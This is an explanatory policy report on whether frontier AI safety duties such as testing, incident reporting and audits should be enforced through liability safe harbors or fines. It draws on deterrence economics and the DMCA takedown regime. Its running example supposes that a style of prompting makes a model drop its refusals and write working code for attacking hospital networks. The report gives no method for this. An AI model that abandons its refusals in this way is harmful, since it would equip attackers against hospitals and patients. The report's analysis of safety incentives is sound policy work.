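# Safe harbors and hard penalties as designs for AI safety obligations

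## What are a safe harbor and a penalty-backed mandate?

A safe harbor is a rule that protects a firm from some legal consequence if the firm meets stated conditions. For example, it might block lawsuits against an AI developer that holds a safety certificate. A penalty-backed mandate is a legal duty that the state can punish a firm for breaching, usually with a civil penalty, which is a fine that applies whether or not anyone was harmed. Under such a mandate, the state might fine a developer that fails to report an accident. Governments have long used both to make companies more careful, and legislators are now choosing between them, or combining them, for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

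Suppose such a developer is two weeks from releasing a new model. While looking into something else, two of its engineers notice that a certain style of prompting seems to make the model drop its refusals and write working code for attacking hospital networks. They have seen this happen twice and do not know how reliably it works. The company can test the model properly, which takes time and leaves a written record. It can tell a regulator, its customers or the public. It can repair the flaw, or hold the model back until it knows how. It can also do nothing, release on schedule, and quite possibly never hear about the flaw again. If things go badly, a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's systems and a patient suffers a lasting injury.

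### What the developer could owe

The patient can sue under tort law, which lets people claim compensation from those who wrongfully injure them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. The California jury instruction it cites defines negligence as "the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm", and leaves jurors to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The patient must also show that the company's carelessness caused her injury, which here means showing that a proper test would have led the company to fix the model or withhold it. Judges often relax the requirement to show causation when the carelessness is plain.

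Under strict liability, people must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. Courts apply it to activities they class as abnormally dangerous, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would put the development, training and release of frontier models in the same class. A developer would then be liable for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent."

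Damages are the money a losing defendant pays to the injured person. Compensatory damages match the loss, and punitive damages are added when the conduct was outrageous, which can include reckless indifference to other people's rights. Damages grow with the injury, but they fall due only after somebody has been harmed, sued, and won or settled. A civil penalty normally goes to the state, and the legislature sets its size or ceiling in advance, so it can be far smaller than damages for the same harm. Schwarcz and Wolff, writing in 2025 for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that California's SB 53 limits its penalties to $1 million even when an incident kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But a penalty, unlike damages, can be imposed on the developer before anyone is harmed.

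A legislature can use both. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2026) summary, the model bill allows private lawsuits, including class actions, as well as civil penalties that the state's Attorney General can seek, and it leaves existing negligence claims in place.

### How a safe harbor differs from a command

*The Truth About Safe Harbors* (Morse, 2025) describes safe harbors as rules that treat particular facts as complying with the law and bringing no penalty, but leave the status of other facts open. Texas Law's *Safe Harbors Aren't Safe For All* (2025) illustrates this with E-Verify, the federal database that more than a million US employers use each year to check whether new hires may legally work. An employer that runs the check faces no penalty if the worker turns out to have been ineligible. An employer that looks at a green card instead lacks this automatic protection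 but has not broken the law by skipping the database, whereas a firm that ignores a mandate is in breach.

In practice, people treat a safe harbor's optional conditions as compulsory. In 2004 the Texas Education Agency told school districts that their special education policies would raise no audit flag if special education students made up no more than 8.5% of enrollment. No rule required districts to meet that figure. Over the following decade the statewide share fell from 11.7% to 8.6%, and the agency withdrew the policy in 2017 after a federal reprimand. A safe harbor can therefore change behavior a lot without requiring anything, but it steers people toward whatever conditions its drafters chose. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, similarly worry that a broad safe harbor would give an AI developer much less reason to take any precaution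 its terms do not list.

The label "safe harbor" does not reliably identify the design discussed here. Davies (2026), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, finds that the US Congress almost never calls a provision a "safe harbor"; judges and agencies attach the name afterwards. HackerOne (2026) and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* use the term for something outside this report's subject, the protection of outside researchers who test models in good faith from developers who might sue them or close their accounts.

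### Forms of protection, from strongest to weakest

Full immunity ends the lawsuit at the outset. The developer does not have to defend its conduct, and the patient recovers nothing from it, whatever the evidence. Section 230, the US statute that protects websites from claims over what their users post, comes close to this. Goldman, in *Designing Optimal Safe Harbors & Immunities*, counts 26 words in its key provision and no prerequisites. Immunity can also carry conditions. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a developer with a certificate from a government-licensed private body should face no tort liability for what users do with its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. This would remove claims like the patient's, though she could still sue the criminal if he is found. The California Senate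 Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, gives the standard objection to any immunity, which is that it makes injured people absorb losses they are not responsible for.

An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. Here the developer has to prove, for example, that it held a valid certificate on the day of release. The patient can challenge that proof, perhaps because the certificate had lapsed or the developer had misled the certifier. If the proof stands, she loses, even if she has good evidence that the developer was careless in other ways.

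Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care unless the patient proves otherwise. This may change little by itself, since a person who sues for negligence has to prove carelessness anyway. It has more effect if the statute also demands unusually strong proof, or if it blocks the inferences that would otherwise let a case with little evidence reach a jury. SB 813, a California bill of 2025, proposed a rebuttable presumption for certified models. Ball accepts a presumption as a fallback but expects it to draw fewer firms into a voluntary scheme than immunity would. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might instead put the burden on the developer when a model malfunctions egregiously, requiring it to prove that it was careful.

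A cap on damages lets a case proceed but limits what the defendant can be ordered to pay. The patient can win and still not be fully compensated. The developer knows the most it could owe, and beyond the cap, further harm adds nothing to its liability. Ball suggests roughly the reverse, a safe harbor that covers only incidents below a threshold such as $500 million in property damage. Above the threshold, the developer would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The difference matters a lot for catastrophic risk, because an ordinary cap protects the developer most in the largest disasters, where Ball's threshold would protect it least.

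Self-report leniency is a reduced or waived penalty for a firm that discloses its own violation. It limits the state's claim against the firm but doesn't affect the patient's lawsuit. The report may even help her case if it becomes public and shows what the firm knew and when.

Confidentiality of reports is the weakest form of safe harbor. The developer must still tell the regulator and can still face a fine or a lawsuit, but journalists, competitors and, under some versions, opposing lawyers cannot obtain the report. An injured patient, for example, can still sue but may lack the document that would have won the case.

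The ranking is rough. A very low cap can be worth more to a developer than a presumption that any competent lawyer can rebut.

### What a shield is worth

A safe harbor that blocks or weakens lawsuits by injured people is a liability shield, or shield for short. Its value depends on something outside it. Ball's essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published on the site Hyperdimensional, describes tort liability as something that "always exists in the background" unless a law removes it. Background liability is what a firm would owe injured people under ordinary law if no shield existed, and it sets the most that a shield can be worth:

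*value of the shield = expected legal cost without it − expected legal cost with it − cost of meeting its conditions*

A developer that never expects to lose a lawsuit has no reason to spend money on earning protection from one.

Nobody knows yet how large AI developers' background liability is. Software companies have mostly escaped tort claims, partly because their terms of service disclaim responsibility, though such terms bind customers and the patient in the example signed nothing. Negligence law also covers purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, Ramakrishnan thinks existing negligence doctrine would give that customer no remedy, so a shield against such claims would remove almost no liability. Claims over physical injury look stronger. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit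 against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle it and four related cases. California has also enacted AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Changes like these make a shield more valuable even if its terms stay the same.

Shields and penalties can work together. A shield from liability is a reward only if companies would otherwise face liability, so a legislature can increase the reward by making that liability harsher, as a strict liability statute would. A law can also combine a shield from lawsuits with a civil penalty, because the shield limits claims by injured people while the penalty is owed to the state. Weil and Arnold add that insurance also depends on the threat of liability, because companies that do not expect to be liable have no reason to insure.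 They also argue that a policy the state forces such companies to buy will not track the real risk.

The serious disagreement is over what developers should have to do in return for protection from liability. Weil and Arnold hold that publishing documents and submitting to outside evaluation do not by themselves justify removing tort liability, and note that a developer can already offer such measures to a jury as evidence of reasonable care. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as a broad shield in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors. They think the case for a shield is strongest where a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that best practice could not plausibly have prevented. The hospital attack might qualify, depending on whether a test in those last two weeks would have caught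 the flaw.

### What the obligations are, and what they are for

Four duties recur in AI safety laws and proposals:

- to publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk;
- to test models for dangerous capabilities and behavior, usually before release;
- to report serious safety incidents to a public authority within a set time;
- to undergo audits, in which independent experts with access to non-public information check the developer's safety claims and practices.

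The choice between designs is separate from the choice of duties, because a legislature can enforce any of these duties with a fine or make it a condition of a safe harbor. Most of them are also easier to satisfy on paper than in substance. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require a company to have some kind of safety policy but contain few standards for what the policy must achieve. The imagined developer could publish a framework, file its reports on time, pass a lenient audit, and still never run the test that its two engineers had in mind.

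The better measure is honest safety practice, which means looking for dangers, reporting them and fixing them, even when no one is checking. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* describes similar steps, defining safe harbors as reduced penalties or immunity for firms that discover, promptly disclose and correct violations. A firm can take some of these steps and not others, for example by testing thoroughly but keeping the results to itself, or by reporting a flaw but shipping the model without fixing it.

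Ordinary liability can encourage developers to fix known dangers but discourage them from investigating suspected ones. The California Senate Judiciary Committee takes the usual view that the risk of a lawsuit pushes companies to test thoroughly and invest in safety. Ramakrishnan agrees that a record of diligence can help a company in court, but argues that it also gives plaintiffs evidence that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that the company knew would still increase the award. Both arguments seem right, but at different stages. The threat of damages gives a developer a strong reason to repair a model it knows will attack hospitals, but if the developer only suspects the danger, the threat is also a reason not to investigate. Ramakrishnan's remedies include extra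 damages or penalties for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, and an independently verifiable legal duty to investigate risks.

Looking for flaws is also the hardest part to observe from outside. A regulator that receives no reports cannot easily tell whether a developer's systems have no flaws or the developer has not looked for them. When reports rise after a change in the law, the systems may have become more dangerous, or developers may be disclosing more of what they find.

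## What does each design give a firm reason to do?

Under a penalty-backed mandate, a firm can compare what it would save by breaking the rule with the fine it expects to pay. Economists trace this way of thinking about deterrence to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The regulator may never catch the firm, so the fine it expects is the full amount multiplied by the chance of detection. If only money matters to the firm, it complies when

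*chance of detection × fine > saving from breaking the rule*

Suppose a developer would save $3 million by skipping a required test, and the regulator catches one skipped test in ten. A fine of $20 million costs the developer $2 million on average, so it skips the test. A fine of $40 million costs it $4 million on average, so it runs the test. The regulator could get the same result by keeping the fine at $20 million and catching one skipped test in five, but it would have to pay for more inspectors, whereas a legislature can raise the fine at no cost. A low cap rules out larger fines. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, so the fine alone would not deter a developer that saves $2 million by a single violation, even if it were certain to be caught.

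The chance of detecting a violation also differs a lot between duties. A modest fine should be enough to get a firm to publish a frontier AI framework, because anyone can check whether it has, but the same fine may do almost nothing to get the firm to run a test that outsiders cannot see.

### Firms that cannot pay

Raising a fine beyond what a firm owns gives the firm no further reason to take care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. He also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cause billions in losses. The utility can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on running it safely. A firm that cannot pay in full for the harm it causes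 is called judgment-proof. A frontier developer rich enough to compensate one injured patient could still be judgment-proof in a large catastrophe.

In Shavell's model, care costs *x* and lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A strictly liable, risk-neutral firm with assets *y* smaller than *L* minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are low enough.

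Negligence works better on firms that can't pay for the harm they might cause, because taking care removes their liability entirely instead of only making an accident less likely. Suppose a firm with $30,000 has a 10% chance of causing a $100,000 loss, and spending $2,000 on care would halve that chance. The care benefits society, since it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the firm expects to lose $3,000 without care and $3,500 with it, so it does nothing. Under negligence, it loses only the $2,000 if it takes care and expects to lose $3,000 if it doesn't, so it takes care. A shield that a firm can earn only by taking real care works the same way, and can influence even a firm that could never pay for the harm. But the shield's conditions must describe the precautions that actually reduce the danger.

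Insurance is a less reliable answer. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on someone else, so there is little reason to buy it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that making insurance compulsory tends to improve safety when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they cannot. Shavell's earlier article imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of coverage. Once insured, the utility may cut back on safety inspections if that would not affect its premium. An insurer of AI developers would face the same difficulty if it could not tell a thorough test from a superficial one. A minimum asset requirement avoids that difficulty, but it keeps out firms that could pay for the average harm they cause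 but not for the worst case.

Direct regulation avoids the problem of limited assets because the firm must take specified precautions before it may operate. Shavell sees two weaknesses in it. The rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a firm that follows them pays nothing for the harm it still causes, so it may do too much of the risky activity. The second weakness applies equally to a full liability shield.

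### Firms that cannot tell what the law requires

The deterrence condition assumes that the firm knows what counts as breaking the rule. Craswell and Calfee observe in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that economic models usually make this assumption, but that it rarely holds in practice, including in tort law. For example, a developer held to "reasonable care" learns what that meant only after a jury has decided.

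A vague standard can lead a firm to take more or less care than the law is likely to require. Extra precautions lower the chance that a jury will find the firm careless, but a lenient jury might excuse a firm that did very little. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, add that the firm's effort may change only slightly while the greater risk of an adverse ruling leaves it much worse off. They think this explains why large, well-advised corporations will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. A safe harbor may therefore appeal even to a developer that does not expect to lose many lawsuits.

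### Lower fines for firms that report themselves

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identify two benefits of letting firms report their own violations. The authorities save the cost of detecting those violations, and the firms face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

Suppose the regulator catches one violation in ten and fines it $50 million, so that a violator who keeps quiet expects to pay $5 million. The regulator now offers to charge only $4.9 million to any firm that reports itself, and violators take the offer. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much on average as before, so firms have hardly any more reason to do it, and inspectors can concentrate on firms that haven't reported a violation. In this model, a firm that reports itself pays far less than the fine for being caught, but about as much as it would expect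 to pay if it kept quiet.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, think the savings may be smaller than they look. The regulator has to keep its inspectors ready even if every violator confesses, because leniency works only if violators who stay silent risk being caught. The firms in Kaplow and Shavell's model also already know about their own violations, but a developer that has seen a suspicious result twice does not yet know whether it has anything to report. A lower penalty for reporting helps only if it also makes the developer willing to investigate. The field evidence on how well leniency does this in practice comes later in this report.

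### Why a firm may prefer not to look

Pfaff and Sanchirico describe a costly environmental review of the Coors Brewing Company's brewery in Golden, Colorado, which found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The company disclosed the emissions, which the state health department would never have known about otherwise, and the department used that disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines.

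An ordinary fine cannot easily solve this problem. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm. The regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated, because investigating creates documents and potential whistleblowers, and 15% of the time if the firm has not. With a fine of $33.3 million, a firm that investigated expects to pay $10 million, which equals the harm and so gives it the right incentive to fix what it found. But a firm that did not investigate expects to pay only $5 million. Investigating therefore saves the firm too little, and if the problem turns out to be too expensive to fix, the firm has doubled its chance of paying the fine. A negligence rule would excuse the firm from paying for problems that cost more to fix than the harm they do, but a firm that did not investigate would still expect to pay too little.

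Pfaff and Sanchirico propose higher fines for firms that have not investigated. In this example, the fine would be $33.3 million for a firm that had investigated and $66.7 million for one that had not, so that both face an expected fine of $10 million. The regulator usually cannot see whether a firm has investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico look for observable signs of whether it has.

The fine can depend on how the regulator found the violation. If it was through an incriminating internal report, the firm had probably investigated and should pay less. In the article's example, 70% of the investigating firms that the regulator catches are caught with such a report, compared with 20% of the others. The right fines are then one and a third times the harm when there is a report and eight times the harm when there is none. (The article prints "one-third" for the first figure, but the calculation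 only works with one and a third.) The lower fine takes away the advantage of never writing the report, although it sounds perverse to fine a firm less when its own files incriminate it.

A self-report is another sign that a firm has investigated. The regulator could charge $10 million to a firm that reports a problem and $66.7 million to one that does not. A firm that investigates and stays silent then faces an expected penalty of $20 million, so it reports. However, a firm may report minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones. The last proposal, "inverse negligence", adds a penalty when the regulator finds a problem that the firm would have chosen to fix if it had looked. Ramakrishnan uses similar reasoning to suggest extra damages for developers that fail to investigate.

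Crimes by employees raise the same problem. Under the traditional US rule, a company is liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. Arlen argued in 1994, and again in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012), that this rule can discourage companies from policing their staff because policing makes the company's punishment more likely. Suppose that monitoring and reporting raise the chance of punishment from 10% to 40%. If the fine is $100 million, the expected fine rises from $10 million to $40 million, and a 50% discount still leaves it at $20 million. The company benefits only if the discount exceeds 75% or monitoring prevents enough crimes to make up the difference. Arlen concludes that the federal sentencing guidelines for companies offer too small a discount, especially to large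 firms whose managers were involved.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favor high penalties with large reductions for firms that monitor and report. A firm that does everything right would still owe a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that on average it pays for the damage its business does. The remaining penalty answers Shavell's worry that firms will do too much of a risky activity, a worry that full immunity for good conduct would bring back.

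The alternative of ordering firms to disclose whatever they learn can backfire, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their basic model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and it is not liable for harm the product causes. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Buyers are suspicious when a firm discloses nothing, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding bad results or never investigated.

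Suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm earns $12 million if buyers know it is safe, $2 million if they know it is dangerous, and $6 million if they don't know. Under compulsory disclosure, testing raises the firm's average earnings from $6 million to $7 million, so it will pay at most $1 million for a test. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm can hide a bad result and still earn about $6 million, which raises its average to $9 million, so it will pay up to $3 million. The firm would therefore run a $2 million test only if it were allowed to hide the result.

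Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, depending on whether the extra good news buyers receive outweighs the bad news firms suppress. Their argument only weakly supports secrecy about frontier models, because it depends on customers making better purchases, and the patient in the hospital attack was not a customer. It better supports pairing a duty to disclose with a duty to test. They accept that the government should require disclosure if it could perfectly control how much firms investigate. In practice, regulators write narrower rules. US bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

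Polinsky and Shavell get the same results under negligence, because firms take the required care and owe nothing. Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules become equivalent, because buyers know they will be compensated and no longer care about the risk. That result does not account for the effect Pfaff and Sanchirico describe, in which an investigation makes it easier to hold the firm liable.

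### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers, all in millions of dollars. A developer can test a model for 2. There is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, which would cost 30 to repair. If the flaw stays in, it does 200 of expected harm, but injured people can recover only 20 of that in court. Testing the model and repairing any flaw costs the developer 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 on average. Doing neither costs it only 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it skips the test, even though this costs society 0.2 × 200 = 40.

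A fine for skipping the test changes this only if the fine times the chance of detection exceeds 4. If the regulator catches one skipped test in ten, the fine must exceed 40.

Even that assumes the developer will repair any flaw it finds, and it may not. Once it has found the flaw, repairing it costs 30, while releasing the model anyway costs only 20 in expected damages. Testing and then releasing the flawed model has an expected cost of 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 6, compared with 8 for testing and repairing. A developer fined only for skipping the test may therefore test, find the flaw and release the model anyway. To get the repair as well, the law has to add more than 10 to the expected cost of releasing a model with a known flaw, perhaps through a second fine or punitive damages.

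Suppose the legislature offers a full liability shield to any developer that publishes safety reports, which cost 1 to produce. The developer pays 1 and avoids 4 in expected damages. It still does not test, society still loses 40, and injured people now recover nothing. With the shield, the expected fine needed to get the developer to test and repair also rises from 4 to 7. Requiring the test and repair as conditions of the shield would not help either, because a developer that does both already owes no damages in this example and would gain nothing from the shield.

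The result changes if courts can collect 50 in damages from the developer. On average, skipping the test then costs the developer 0.2 × 50 = 10, while testing and repairing any flaw still costs 8. If the test finds a flaw, the developer would also rather pay 30 for the repair than 50 in damages, so it tests and repairs even without a fine or shield.

But suppose the developer's test records would also help plaintiffs in other cases, adding 3 to its expected liability. Care now costs 11 and ignorance costs 10, so the developer skips the test again. A narrow shield that keeps plaintiffs from using those records would remove the 3, and the developer would go back to testing. An expected fine of more than 1 for skipping the test would have the same effect.

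| Situation | Skip the test | Test and repair | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts recover 20 | 4 | 8 | Skip |
| Courts recover 20, expected fine of 5 for skipping | 9 | 8 | Test, if the developer must repair what it finds |
| Courts recover 20, full shield for published reports | 1 | 8 | Skip |
| Courts recover 50 | 10 | 8 | Test |
| Courts recover 50, test records add 3 | 10 | 11 | Skip |
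| Courts recover 50, narrow shield for test records | 10 | 8 | Test |

The narrow shield works because it leaves the 10 in place. If the legislature instead gave this developer the full shield for published reports, skipping the test would cost it only 1, and it would have no reason to run it. But the narrow shield also deprives people with those other claims of good evidence. With these costs, it changes the outcome only if courts can recover between 40 and 55 of the 200. Below that range, the developer skips the test even with the shield, and above it, the developer tests even without one.

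### Developers in a race

The example has only one developer, so testing costs it only money. A developer with rivals may also lose its lead. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which two developers choose in each round whether to take safety precautions. Precautions cost money and slow a developer down. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. A winner that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies do well.

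Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and carries a 50% risk of disaster. We ignore the smaller costs and earnings along the way, and measure payoffs per round, with 1 equal to the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race. Two safe developers then get 0.5 each, and two unsafe ones expect 0.375 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one expects 0.75 and leaves its rival with nothing. Both developers would prefer that both be safe rather than both unsafe, but each does better by being unsafe whatever the other does.

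Han and colleagues find this kind of conflict when the risk of disaster lies between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe development. With *s* = 1.5, that range is 33% to 78%. Developers take precautions on their own when the risk is higher, and both do better by going fast when it is lower. Having developers start out safe and then copy their rival's previous move does not help.

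The model then lets safe developers punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct, or reward safe ones by speeding them up, for example by sharing staff and knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. In the middle range, punishment generally reduced unsafe behavior at least as well as reward, and could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Reward did better only where it slowed the giver a lot but sped up the recipient much more. At low risk, highly efficient punishment, unlike reward, held back fast development that would have left the developers better off. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions when it is clearly high.

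This model is quite different from a choice between safe harbors and penalties. Rivals, rather than a state, provide the rewards and punishments, and there are no courts. Developers can see afterwards whether a rival took precautions, which removes the problem of hidden testing. A disaster also harms only the developer that caused it. If the model also counted the injured patient's losses, going fast would be the better choice in fewer cases.

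Han and colleagues also tried a version in which an unsafe developer might be detected in any round and lose everything it earned in that round, and their findings stayed the same. When the prize for finishing first is large enough, losing one round's earnings changes little, but a delayed release can make the developer lose the race.

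## How did the internet safe harbors change what platforms did?

Congress gave online services two liability shields within three years. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects them from most claims over what their users post, with almost no conditions. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, or DMCA (1998), protects them from claims over their users' copyright infringement, but only if they meet a list of conditions. Many companies rely on both, so comparing the two shields gives some idea of how a shield's conditions affect what a firm looks for and removes.

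### What a host must do under Section 512

In the 1990s, internet companies faced a real risk of having to pay for their users' copyright infringement. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, describes how they persuaded Congress to create four safe harbors, for carrying data, caching it, hosting users' material and linking to it. The hosting safe harbor covers sites such as YouTube.

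A host must first register an agent with the Copyright Office so that copyright owners know where to send complaints. An owner who finds an infringing copy sends the agent a notice that identifies the work and the copy and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use. The host must then remove the copy promptly, but it does not have to work out whether the complaint is right.

The user who posted the material can respond with a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that they believe in good faith the removal was a mistake. The host passes this to the copyright owner and has to restore the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues the user first. A host that follows the procedure is not liable to the user for removing lawful material. The procedure is meant to let a court, rather than the host, settle the dispute.

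Other conditions apply even if nobody has complained. The host must have, and reasonably implement, a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". It must remove material if it knows the material is infringing or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge). It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

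A host that fails these conditions is subject to ordinary copyright law, under which damages can be very high. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a copyright owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed without proving any loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful.

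### How the knowledge rule affects a host's wish to look

In 2007 the media company Viacom sued YouTube for $1 billion over tens of thousands of clips from its television shows and films. YouTube removed clips when Viacom sent notices, but its staff knew that infringement was widespread, and some internal estimates put copyrighted material at three-quarters or more of what people watched. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012), a federal appeals court held that this general awareness did not disqualify YouTube from the safe harbor. Ochoa explains that courts require knowledge of specific infringing material because a host would otherwise have to search for it, and Section 512 expressly does not require hosts to monitor their services.

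This protects a host that does not look, but it can leave a host that does look worse off. In 2006 Jawed Karim, one of YouTube's founders, had written a report naming well-known shows whose clips were on the site, and had recommended removing the most blatant ones. The appeals court thought a jury could infer from the report that Karim had found particular clips, which is the kind of knowledge that ends the protection if the clips stay up. Nobody could have drawn that inference about a founder who had never checked. (The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled the following year.)

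Suppose a host's staff check 1,000 uploads, remove 40 that are obviously pirated and leave 10 that look suspicious. If those 10 do infringe, the copyright owners can argue that the host knew about them. If the staff had checked nothing, the host would have kept its safe harbor for all 50 until somebody sent a notice. Pfaff and Sanchirico found the same problem in environmental audits, where the firm risks a fine rather than the loss of a safe harbor.

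Courts have softened the effect in two ways. The *Viacom* court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge, so a host can lose its protection if it deliberately avoids confirming something it strongly suspects. Courts have also held that the ability to remove material does not by itself amount to the "right and ability to control" infringement. Otherwise, every host capable of taking down a clip would risk its safe harbor by having the power that Section 512 requires it to use. But neither ruling gives a host a reason to start looking for infringement. Willful blindness is hard to prove, and it does not cover a firm that simply never set up a screening team.

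Some hosts looked for infringing uploads even though Section 512 did not require it. In 2007, YouTube introduced Content ID, a system that compares uploads with reference files from copyright owners, who can then block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. YouTube also had a billion-dollar lawsuit to defend and licensing deals to negotiate with film studios and record labels, and it's hard to say how much each contributed. Content ID is therefore weak evidence that the safe harbor encouraged monitoring, although the safe harbor evidently did not prevent it.

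### What the takedown system produced

The best evidence on how services behaved comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016), which combines three studies. The first used surveys and confidential interviews with more than three dozen respondents, including online services, copyright owners and the companies that send notices for them. Many services still received a manageable number of notices and had people read them. At some of the largest, automated systems sent and processed so many notices that little human review was possible, and a few services had largely replaced notices with filtering.

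The services generally valued the arrangement. In *The rise of the robo notice*, Karaganis and Urban (2015) quote an entrepreneur who called notice and takedown "written into the DNA" of the internet sector. They credit it with leaving ample room for new search engines and sites built on users' posts. A start-up could host strangers' material without first hiring people to check all of it.

The second study examined the notices themselves, using a representative sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about one request in 25, the material at the link did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, there would be roughly 4.5 million such mismatches among all 108 million requests.

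The third study looked at requests to Google Image Search, which more often came from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of these raised questions, but one person had sent more than half of them, so the figure is a poor guide to small senders in general. The kinds of error are more informative. Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017) report that the problems in automated notices were mostly in identifying the work, while smaller senders more often had a doubtful legal claim. Better matching software would fix some of the identification errors but hardly any of the doubtful claims.

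A questionable notice can still point to real infringement. The researchers judged notices mainly by their text and what was visible at the link, and no court ruled on any of the claims. Google Search links to material instead of hosting it, so its notices may not be typical of those that hosts receive. Doubtful notices still matter, however. In interviews, services told the researchers that they sometimes removed material when unsure about a complaint, and that users rarely sent counter-notices.

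The incentives explain that behavior. A host that rejects a valid notice may lose its safe harbor and face up to $150,000 in damages for a single work, whereas a host that accepts an invalid one normally loses nothing. The removal instead harms the user, who has to swear an oath and risk a federal lawsuit to get the material back. Section 512 was therefore quite effective at getting services to act on notices, but much less effective at getting them to check whether the notices were valid. Later sections cover Germany's NetzDG and the EU's Digital Services Act, which attach fines to comparable duties.

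The Copyright Office reviewed Section 512 in 2020 and called the system "unbalanced" in its summary, *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 512*. Online services had told the Office that Section 512 was a success, while copyright owners complained that individual creators could hardly use it and that material reappeared as fast as they had it removed. The Office inferred from this "sharp divergence", in a passage quoted in Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Copyright Office Weighs in on "Unbalanced" DMCA Safe Harbor System*, that the system had failed to achieve the balance Congress wanted. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) objects that this reasoning leaves out the public.

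The inference does seem weak, because copyright owners would be unhappy with any system that left a lot of infringement in place, even if further enforcement would cost more than it was worth. The Office's criticisms of particular court rulings were stronger. IPWatchdog's *Section 512 Report Suggests Fine-Tuning Knowledge and Eligibility Requirements* (2020) describes one of them, that courts had accepted casual, unwritten policies on repeat infringers.

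### Cox's thirteen strikes

An internet access provider such as Cox Communications cannot take anything down, because the copying is over by the time a complaint arrives. Its main requirement under Section 512 is therefore the repeat-infringer policy. Cox's policy had 13 steps, from polite requests to closing the account. In 2013 and 2014, record labels sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music files. Ochoa reports that Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills.

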